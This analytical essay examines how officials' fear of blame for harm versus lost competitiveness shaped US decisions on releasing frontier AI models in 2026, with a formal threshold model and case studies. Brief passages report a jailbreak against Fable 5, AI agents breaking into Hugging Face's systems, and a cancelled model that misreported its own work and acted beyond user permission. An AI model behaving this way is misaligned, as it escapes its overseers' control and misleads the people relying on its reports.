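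When the Commerce Department's directive took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in June, the complaints went well beyond Anthropic's lost sales. Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, argued that the restrictions were creating uncertainty in the cybersecurity market and wasting a short-lived chance to repair American networks. Ferren wanted as many defenders as possible to have such models, even if some criminals got them too. Ferren also thought the decision hurt American credibility abroad. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly told G7 leaders that the decision showed the danger of relying on American models.

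Security experts can speak for the hospitals that lose from a delay, so those hospitals have more of a voice than the earlier comparison with the family in Saginaw suggests. But an expert can usually describe only a general risk, not a particular victim.

Those with the most to lose from delay often have direct access to the White House. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that the National Cyber Director's office held two meetings about the security risks of advanced AI as the administration worked on its policy, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other with technology trade groups. Carney could complain to other heads of government. Ordinary customers have to rely on the press, members of Congress or a developer that shares their interest.

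Developers do not always complain together about a delay, because one may gain customers while a rival's model waits for approval. Anthropic also had less goodwill to draw on than most developers, because its relations with the government had broken down after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official who delays a model from a company the president favours should expect more trouble. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of frontier developers were even calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump resisted because of China.

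The harm from lost competitiveness is also hard to prove. If American models lead by three to eight months, a 30-day wait equals between an eighth and a third of that lead, but it may hardly shrink the technical lead because the developer can keep working on its next model while the current one waits. The developer does lose sales, and foreign customers may switch to a competitor. If China later catches up, people can point to many other causes, including its own research and its access to chips.

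People can usually see the damage when a model causes harm, but they have trouble connecting it to an official. If an official delays a model, they may know exactly who ordered the delay but have little idea how much it hurt competitiveness. Uncertainty about the size of the loss protects an official less than uncertainty about who is responsible, because a developer can start complaining before anyone has measured the loss.

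### Regulators who paid for caution

Critics attacked FDA leaders in 2025 and 2026 for refusing drugs, but patients' lives were at stake as well as companies' profits. Two cases from 2025 show more directly what can happen to regulators whom a government considers bad for growth.

On January 21, 2025, the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can block company mergers. Bokkerink was less than halfway through a five-year term. The interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business.

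The government described Bokkerink's departure as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) as a resignation. In *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA*, the Department for Business and Trade (2025) thanked Bokkerink and said the outgoing chair had delivered on all five priorities set at the start of the term. In a statement to Parliament, *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), ministers repeated that they had accepted a resignation. But the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reports that ministers forced the change because the CMA had not convinced them that it was focused enough on growth. Government sources told the BBC that they wanted to send a signal while the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was courting investors in Davos. Classic FM's *Chair of UK's competition regulator removed by government* (2025) also describes Bokkerink as "effectively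 ousted", and adds that the prime minister and two colleagues had written to regulators on Christmas Eve telling them to remove barriers to growth.

These accounts differ on whether Bokkerink chose to leave, but they all connect the departure to the government's push for growth. None identifies a merger that the CMA had wrongly blocked. The authority had recently delayed a deal between the mobile networks Vodafone and Three, then approved it. In 2023 it had initially blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Britain "bad for business" at the time, but described the authority as "tough and fair" after it approved a restructured deal.

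The chair does not normally decide such cases either. According to the BBC, a panel of independent experts decides whether large mergers can go ahead. Bokkerink seems to have taken the blame for the agency's general reputation, much as Trump was blamed in August 2026 for break-ins that no approval had caused. The departing chair warned that competition authorities could become "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests".

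The American case concerned a whole agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he accused the commission of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while neglecting the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs of such risk aversion". The order lists artificial intelligence among the industries that need more nuclear power. In a fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the White House also complains of an "overly risk-averse culture".

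The order required the commission to cut staff overall, though the commission could still add people in areas such as licensing new reactors. It also reduced the commission's committee of safety advisers to the minimum the law allows. The commission would have to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing one within a year. A cap on the fees it could collect from applicants would enforce these deadlines. The deadlines might encourage hasty approvals, as those for drug reviews seem to have done.

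Trump's stated reasons only partly support the charge of excessive caution. According to his order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete. The commission has authorised far fewer since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. This wording implies that companies failed to bring some approved reactors into service. The commission's caution cannot explain that part of the shortfall, although costly safety requirements might have contributed.

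In the order, Trump also argued that the commission can earn more by taking longer, because it charges applicants by the hour. That motive is different from fear of an accident, and the order gives no evidence about how much either one mattered. Congress had already made a similar complaint in 2024, when it told the commission not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

A Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States both penalised regulators for caution. Because these are cases in which regulators visibly suffered, we can't tell from them how often cautious regulators are penalised. Neither government had a recent disaster in mind when it acted. Ministers would find it harder to demand faster approvals just after a reactor accident, or after a cyberattack that used a newly approved model.

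### What the polls leave out

In a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Those who said too fast included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, conducted the survey.

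In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. An official might conclude that voters would be far angrier about a harmful release than about a delay.

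Voters care about competition, though how much depends on the question. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent agreed that staying ahead of China is important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

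*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to reduce this risk by slowing down and possibly falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. A president who listens mostly to them would see blame for harm and blame for lost competitiveness as more evenly matched than the AP-NORC figures suggest.

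None of this shows whom people would blame. Someone can fear AI without believing that the government could have prevented a particular attack, or without knowing which official was responsible. Many people seem to have other culprits in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, against 33 per cent more worried about autonomous agents, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that nearly three in four thought technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm. Criminals and developers might take most of the blame before anyone thought about who had approved the model.

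Worry about AI may also have little effect on how people vote. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The survey came before the summer's break-ins, which may have made AI matter more to voters.

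A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October came closer to the question of responsibility. It found that 57 per cent of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. But 54 per cent said the same about Congress, which does not decide when individual models come out, so people were evidently judging politicians' general attitude to AI. In the same poll, 84 per cent saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62 per cent feared that it could get out of control. An official who holds a model back for 60 days of security tests will do little to reassure someone worried about losing a job.

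Researchers could measure blame more directly with an experiment. They could describe the same cyberattack, carried out with an AI model, to all participants, but tell half that a government agency had tested and cleared the model and the other half that no agency had examined it. Participants would then divide the blame between the criminals, the developer, the agency and the president. A second experiment could describe an agency that had delayed a useful model. By comparing the results, researchers would learn much more about an official's incentives than they would from another survey question about whether AI is moving too fast.

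### Which blame each official has more reason to fear

An elected leader will probably worry more about blame for lost competitiveness from day to day, and more about blame for harm after a conspicuous disaster. Developers, investors and foreign leaders can reach a president directly, and Trump has made AI central to economic policy. But critics also blame the president for harms they cannot trace to anyone in particular. The best objection to this judgement is the August criticism, which showed that some of Trump's own supporters were angry about harm before any cleared model had caused a disaster. However, the criticism seems to have done Trump little political damage. At the end of September he responded to public concern with a voluntary safety agreement with company leaders, which set out no consequences for breaking it, and he continued to oppose a slowdown. Trump also cannot run for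 a third term, so voters angry about AI can punish only his party.

A political appointee should fear whichever error the president minds more. Under Trump that has usually been delay, as Hassett's experience suggests. The appointee's job also matters. Axios reports that people working on economic and technology policy worried about slowing deployment, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack carried out with AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent would therefore face more blame for lost competitiveness, and National Cyber Director Cairncross would face more blame for harm. Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, is an exception because he proposed holding models back until they were proven safe.

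All appointees should arguably fear blame for harm more than blame for lost competitiveness, because after an attack a president can dismiss the appointee who cleared the model, even if the appointee was only following the president's wishes. Appointees who expect to stay for several years should take this risk seriously.

The NSA Director has more reason to fear blame for harm than for lost competitiveness. Missing a dangerous hacking tool would embarrass an agency that specialises in hacking, and the decision about whether a model counts as covered can be traced to the director. Labelling too many models as covered could annoy a president who wants American companies to move quickly, and the president can remove the director. But the label does not itself stop a release, so the director can be cautious at little risk and leave others to take the blame for a delay.

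Career evaluators should also worry more about being blamed for harm than for lost competitiveness. If criminals use a model in an attack, journalists and congressional investigators will want to know what the test report said. A developer angry about a delay can call the White House, so it has less reason to pursue an individual tester. Staff at the nuclear commission could lose their jobs over their agency's reputation for caution, which counts against this judgement. The Commerce Department's testing centre is even more exposed, since it has a small budget and depends on developers' cooperation. But that should worry its managers more than an individual evaluator, who could do little to save the centre by softening one report and would risk a lot if the model proved dangerous.

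Members of an expert committee probably have the least to fear from either kind of blame, because outsiders find it hard to hold any one member responsible for a group decision. The British government removed the CMA's chair but left in place the panel that decides on large mergers. The panel's members were still exposed to political pressure, because the business department appoints them and 11 of the 33 were due to step down later that year. Ministers could therefore replace a third of the panel without dismissing anyone.

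## What US officials did in 2026 and how far blame explains it

Between April and July 2026, US officials repeatedly had to choose between caution and speed. The table compares what they did with what each kind of fear would have led them to do.

| Decision | Fear of blame for harm | Fear of competitiveness blame | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April:** who else may use Mythos | Keep the group small | Let more companies in | Stalled wider access |
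| **May:** whether models need proof of safety | Support the idea | Disown it | Disowned it within about a day |
| **May to June:** length of the review | Keep 90 days | Shorten it or drop the order | Cut it to 30 days |
| **June 9:** launch of Fable | Ask for a delay | Let it go ahead | Reportedly raised no objection |
| **June 12:** warning about Fable | Pull it at once | Leave it on sale during repairs | Forced it offline |
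| **June 26 to July 1:** return of Mythos and Fable | Hold out for more tests | Restore both quickly | Restored them in two steps, with conditions |
| **June 25 to July 9:** launch of GPT-5.6 | Limit it for months | Set no limits | Limited it for 13 days |

Each fear fits some of these decisions, and the last two look like compromises. This only weakly supports a theory of blame, because two opposite fears can explain almost any decision in hindsight. The theory would be more useful if it could explain why officials switched course when they did.

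### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic had already decided against releasing Mythos to the public, so officials did not have to make that decision in April. *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a Politico report, describes how the company shared the model with a few dozen technology and security organisations so they could fix their software first.

Some of those companies warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). The White House then reportedly stalled a wider rollout. Officials gave a shortage of computing power as one important reason. Such a shortage would justify limiting access even to a harmless model, so the delay is poor evidence that officials feared blame for an attack.

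On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would allow the release of risky models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). That night Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was not "picking winners and losers". The next day a senior official told Politico that Hassett's words had been taken "out of context a little bit" and that only one or two colleagues were intent on regulation. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI models (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

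Industry reacted before any company had lost sales. Daniel Castro, who runs a think tank that Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta help to fund, told Politico that a developer could suffer badly if a rival won approval weeks earlier. The White House's quick retreat is consistent with a fear of being blamed for harming competitiveness. But Hassett may have misdescribed the plan. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, so Wiles may have been correcting a colleague rather than abandoning a policy.

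On May 21, Trump postponed an order he was due to sign that day. He told reporters that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and mandatory licensing was already ruled out (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). Between the previous evening and that morning, Trump had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March. None of the three ran an agency that would have to answer for a cyberattack, and a launch delay could hurt the companies Zuckerberg and Musk owned.

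The officials who would have to answer for an attack were more cautious. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays a later Politico report, describes three camps. Sacks wanted the lightest rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, fearing that China would obtain them. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily show the government their models. Bessent was cautious despite being responsible for growth, because the Treasury also looks after the financial system and he was worried about what Mythos could do to it.

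Trump signed the order on June 2 with a window of up to 30 days. Thirty days is 7 to 10 per cent of a typical model's useful life, compared with 21 to 30 per cent for 90 days. The draft already banned mandatory licensing, so the shorter window was the main concession to developers. Fear of being blamed for lost competitiveness explains the cut well, but it doesn't explain why Trump signed any order less than two weeks after saying a similar one might be a blocker.

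### Why Fable went offline

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the public and gave the stronger Mythos 5 only to a limited group. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The Commerce Department had tested Fable and found no significant concerns, according to a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

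Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found what they considered a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards, and Jassy worried that attackers could use it to reach Mythos's hacking abilities. He called even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose. At least five other companies also called officials.

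Early in the afternoon of Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they did not describe. Anthropic kept the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a special licence to supply them abroad or to any foreigner, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to comply, so by about 10 p.m. everyone had lost access.

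Fable did not change between Tuesday and Friday, but an official who had let it go ahead became much easier to blame. Before Jassy's call, critics would have struggled to show that officials should have expected an attack, because the government's own tests had been reassuring. After it, anyone investigating an attack would have found that the head of one of the world's largest companies had personally warned the treasury secretary. An official who feared blame for harm would act fast after such a warning, whether or not the flaw was serious.

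An official who cared only about security would also act fast on a convincing warning, so how far blame explains the response depends largely on how good Amazon's evidence was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but several officials also told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading and that GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the research, thought the government had overreacted.

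An administration official told Axios, however, that no other model had reached the bar set by Mythos. Officials also had a reason for alarm unrelated to Amazon. According to the White House, Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls over it a couple of weeks before. A source close to Anthropic replied that the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing a threat.

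On balance, the technical case for an immediate shutdown looks weak, which supports blame avoidance as an explanation for how quickly officials acted. This evidence is not decisive, because they had less than a day to judge the warning and could have made an honest mistake.

Once Fable was offline, officials defended themselves against both kinds of blame. One told Axios that innovation was the administration's first priority "but our hands were tied". Another said of Anthropic, "They screwed us." A third complained of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anyone who accepted this account would credit officials with protecting the country and blame Anthropic for the lost business. Hood describes this kind of presentation, but officials who had acted for other reasons would also have found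 it useful afterwards.

### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline while the Pentagon and the NSA deliberated, according to Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Companies had meanwhile switched to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

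Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said on June 12 that the models must stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. The conditions Lutnick later announced instead covered Anthropic's behaviour, with the company agreeing to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and worry about foreign rivals, but no official has confirmed this.

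Such conditions would help an official defend the decision to let Fable return, since critics could no longer say that nothing had changed. Some of the conditions probably also made Fable safer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes this kind of vetting, complains that the restored Fable sends more requests to weaker models. But a promise to help with future standards would not stop an attack the following week. Anthropic also promised to give the government its frontier models before release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) interprets this promise as an attempt to avoid another shutdown.

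### GPT-5.6 and the models after it

Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that every relevant part of the government should have tested and approved the model.

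The limited release began on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and received feedback on them. The company's own tests had been fairly reassuring. When it tested the strongest version on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

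The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had consented, and OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Bessent, but did not list them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

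Officials who feared only being blamed for harm would probably not have accepted a delay of just 13 days, about as long as Altman had told staff to expect. They would not have asked for any delay if their only fear had been blame for hurting competitiveness. Acting before launch also spared them much of the criticism they had received over Fable, because no customer lost a tool already in use. This may mean they had become better at managing blame, or only at managing releases.

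The next big release is harder to interpret. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety tests. On September 3 the company gave the model to a limited group of organisations, with ordinary customers to follow within days. Officials may have been content to let the developer be cautious. Or they may have asked for the delay privately, since by then the White House had completed its review framework and, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, planned to show it only to the companies involved.

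### The report about "political fallout"

Only one report says directly that officials were thinking about blame. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (May 5, 2026) said that officials wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI. The news agency was summarising a New York Times article from the day before, which was based on interviews with US officials and people who knew about the discussions.

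AFP's summary doesn't name the officials or quote them on this point. AFP attributes a second motive to them in the same sentence as the first: they wanted to find out whether advanced models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The summary also mentions public anxiety about jobs, energy costs, education and mental health, which a review of models' hacking skills would not relieve.

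The report is reasonable evidence that some people in the administration were worried about blame when they began to consider an order, but it cannot show why officials acted against Fable five weeks later. Officials who wanted to avoid political fallout may also have sincerely wanted to prevent the attack, since preventing it would achieve both aims. The two motives favor different decisions only when an official expects a measure to reduce blame without reducing danger, or the reverse.

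### Security, retaliation and rivalry

The simplest alternative to blame avoidance is that officials acted on sincere judgements about security. This explains why they treated GPT-5.6 much as they had treated Mythos, and why they relented after the developers made changes. It explains the June 12 decision less well. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it reportedly had the same abilities, and the NSA, which knows more about hacking than any other agency, took no part in the decision. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that resolving the dispute might depend on a change of attitude at Anthropic, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A change of attitude would not fix a technical flaw. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, argues that even the administration did not know what standard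 would satisfy it.

Many observers suspected retaliation. In February Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and told every federal agency to stop using its products. The day after Fable went offline, Hegseth boasted of throwing the company out of the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the feud makes it hard to tell whether safety or dislike motivated the decision. The Center for American Progress, though skeptical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

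Several facts count against retaliation as the main motive. Officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic could have objected before June 9. White House and intelligence officials were promoting a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA at the time. Two weeks later the administration also restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel. But Anthropic received harsher treatment, with a 90-minute deadline and then a threat of prosecution, while OpenAI only received a request. This is partly because Fable was already on sale, but distrust probably explains some of the harshness.

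Rivalry between offices also played a part. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said they were working closely together. One week after that report, Cairncross's office was one of two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The office may have been trying to regain influence, though making such requests is also part of its job.

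Commerce Secretary Lutnick gained the most. He had reportedly been out of favour for straying from the agreed message on television, but after the letter to Anthropic a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". The public seldom credits an official for a correct refusal, but Lutnick's colleagues credited him within a week, before anyone could know whether the decision had prevented anything. An ambitious appointee might therefore restrict a model to win approval inside the government, even without fearing blame.

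These explanations can all be partly true. Blame seems best at explaining why officials acted on June 12 and not on June 9. The feud helps explain how harshly they acted, and rivalry helps explain which offices took the lead. Researchers could test this account against documents from the time.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fear of blame for harm | Messages about how an attack would look after Jassy's warning, or faster action on warnings from prominent people than on equally serious test results |
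| Security judgement | A technical assessment written before the 90-minute demand, with GPT-5.5 tested in the same way |
| Retaliation | Plans to restrict Fable before anyone reported a flaw, or a similar flaw that officials ignored in a favoured company's model |
| Rivalry between offices | Offices that acted without telling each other, or opposed a restriction until they could control it |
| Wish to use the models first | Intelligence agencies that asked for a delay while they put a model to use |

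The last explanation has received too little attention. One official told Politico in May that early access was partly meant to let intelligence agencies study and exploit new models before Russia and China knew what the models could do. That would give officials a reason to delay a model even if they expected no attack and no blame.

Most of these documents are probably classified or will stay private for years. How officials act in later cases may be easier to observe. Suppose a prominent company reports a jailbreak in a model from a developer that the president likes. If officials again act within a day, retaliation will look like a less plausible explanation. Blame avoidance will look more plausible if they act only when the warning becomes public.

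### Calling the scheme voluntary

Officials can use the word "voluntary" to deflect both kinds of blame, by saying that the developer chose to release a harmful model or to delay a safe one.

Trump had no statute that would let him create a permit system. Sacks, who feared that licensing would let the largest companies capture their regulator, had pressed for the order's clause ruling one out. The clause was in the draft before the government restricted either Fable or GPT-5.6. On this evidence, law and ideology explain the order's wording at least as well as blame avoidance does.

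Officials' later statements are more suspicious. In June they complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, which makes little sense if companies were free to ignore it. In July, after OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". Both statements would be useful to someone trying to avoid blame, because the first faulted a developer for disobeying the government and the second placed all responsibility on developers. A lawyer might also have advised the second statement, because admitting that the White House approves models would invite a lawsuit.

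If officials were trying to avoid blame, it did not work well. In August, critics blamed the White House for responding too weakly to the summer's break-ins, and the Center for American Progress objects that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

### Staged release

Staged release also suits an official who fears blame. It lets developers make some sales and gives defenders a head start, and after an attack the official can say the release began cautiously.

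But developers adopted staged release before officials asked for it. Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group in April, and in May OpenAI gave selected users a hacking tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber. When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations first, the government was following Anthropic's method. Early access can also benefit defenders, whatever officials fear. GPT-5.6 is the clearest case in which officials imposed staging on an unwilling developer. Altman announced the limited release as "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

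The way officials ran that release is evidence against blame avoidance. They commented on individual customers, so if one of those customers had leaked or misused the model, critics could have traced the failure to whoever had accepted that customer. An official who wanted only protection from blame would have asked OpenAI to choose its own partners. Checking the list makes more sense as a security measure, particularly after the argument over Anthropic's customer with alleged Chinese ties.

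### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its own researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

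A developer can evidently hold back a release without an official forcing it to. Blame may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the company could expect severe criticism if a model known to exceed its instructions did something similar. Unlike an official, OpenAI would also have borne many of the ordinary costs of a bad release, since customers don't want to pay for software that misreports its own work.

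Refusing was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for the government. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company still had a new product to sell, and it expected its next models to be more capable. Nobody could accuse it of favouring a competitor. If Lutnick had blocked the same model, OpenAI could have complained to the president, and officials would have had to defend the decision with test results they might not have wanted to publish.

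Because of OpenAI's decision, officials didn't have to make that choice, and they might not have faced it anyway. The benchmark under the June order measures how well a model can hack. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were dishonesty and overstepping its instructions, so government testers who looked only at hacking could have missed them.

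## What changes when the decision is shared

The official in the threshold model decides alone and takes all the blame. Most approving officials share the decision in one of four ways.

| Form of sharing | What it takes to clear a model | What a participant can say after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Enough members in favour | "It would have passed without me" |
| Chain of sign-offs | Agreement from every office in the chain | "Four other offices checked it too" |
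| Delegation to experts | A favourable opinion from the experts | "I followed their advice", or, from the experts, "We only advised" |
| Overlapping offices | No objection from any office able to stop it | "That was another office's job" |

These excuses depend on diffusion of responsibility. When more people take part in a decision, each feels less responsible for it, or outsiders hold each less responsible. One can happen without the other, as when a committee member feels barely involved but the press blames them for everything.

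It also matters whether a participant was pivotal, meaning that they alone could have changed the outcome by acting differently. If a committee of five clears a model by three votes to two, each of the three was pivotal. If the vote is four to one, nobody was, and each of the four can truthfully say that their vote changed nothing. In a chain of sign-offs, everyone who signed was pivotal because any of them could have stopped the release, so they have to argue instead that others had checked the model.

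How officials share a decision can change the outcome even if nobody's fear of blame changes. Suppose each of five officials has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, and their mistakes are independent. They would clear the model more than 99 per cent of the time by majority vote, but only 59 per cent of the time if every official had to sign off, because one mistaken objection would stop it.

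### Dividing the blame

The threshold of an official who cares only about blame was *R* / (*R* + *A*), where *R* is the expected blame for a wrongful refusal and *A* is the expected blame for a harmful approval. If *n* officials share both kinds of blame equally, each faces *R*/*n* and *A*/*n*. The *n* cancels, so the threshold does not change.

Sharing the decision moves the threshold only if it dilutes one kind of blame more than the other. The table applies this to the two officials from the earlier calculation. Both face blame of 8 for a harmful approval, but for a wrongful refusal one faces 0.2 and the other faces 4.

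| How five officials share the blame | Threshold if seldom blamed for refusing | Threshold if often blamed for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Equally for both errors | 2.4% | 33% |
| Equally for harm, but one person takes all the blame for refusing | 11% | 71% |
| Equally for refusing, but one person takes all the blame for harm | 0.5% | 9% |

A chain of sign-offs can concentrate the blame for refusing, because a developer can easily identify the one office that objected, while everyone who signed shares the blame for an attack. If a single technical expert certifies the model as safe and the whole committee answers complaints about delay, blame for harm is more likely to fall on that expert. Uneven sharing can correct a bias as well as create one, since the public's threshold in this example is 10 per cent.

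Even equal sharing helps if officials also care about the public, because public losses don't shrink when more people sit on the committee. If officials give public losses the same weight as their own blame, splitting the blame five ways raises the cautious official's threshold from 6.6 to 8.9 per cent and lowers the permissive official's from 23 to 14.5 per cent, bringing both closer to 10 per cent.

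The main drawback of sharing blame equally is that each official has less reason to investigate. Suppose the official who is often blamed for refusing has to judge a model with a 20 per cent risk of being dangerous. Clearing it carries an expected blame of 1.6 and refusing it 3.2, so the official would clear it. Reading the full test results would show for certain whether the model was dangerous, which would remove the expected blame of 1.6. If the reading takes effort worth 0.5, an official working alone would do it. If five officials share the blame, each would save only 0.32 by reading, which is less than the effort, so none of them would do it. They would all be better off if they gave the job to one person and compensated that person.

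Offices that rely on each other to catch dangers can lose the benefit of having more people look. If one careful office misses a real danger 30 per cent of the time, five equally careful offices working independently would all miss it about once in 400 cases. But if each relies on the others and becomes careless enough to miss it 80 per cent of the time, all five would miss it in about a third of cases, slightly more often than the single careful office would. Real offices would do worse still if they all read the same test report, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

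### Whom people punish for a shared decision

Economists have tested who gets blamed by letting people pay to punish each other. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put Zurich students into groups of four to divide 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave A and player B nine each and the other two players one each. A could also let B choose. One of the two players who stood to lose could then give up a point to take up to seven from the others.

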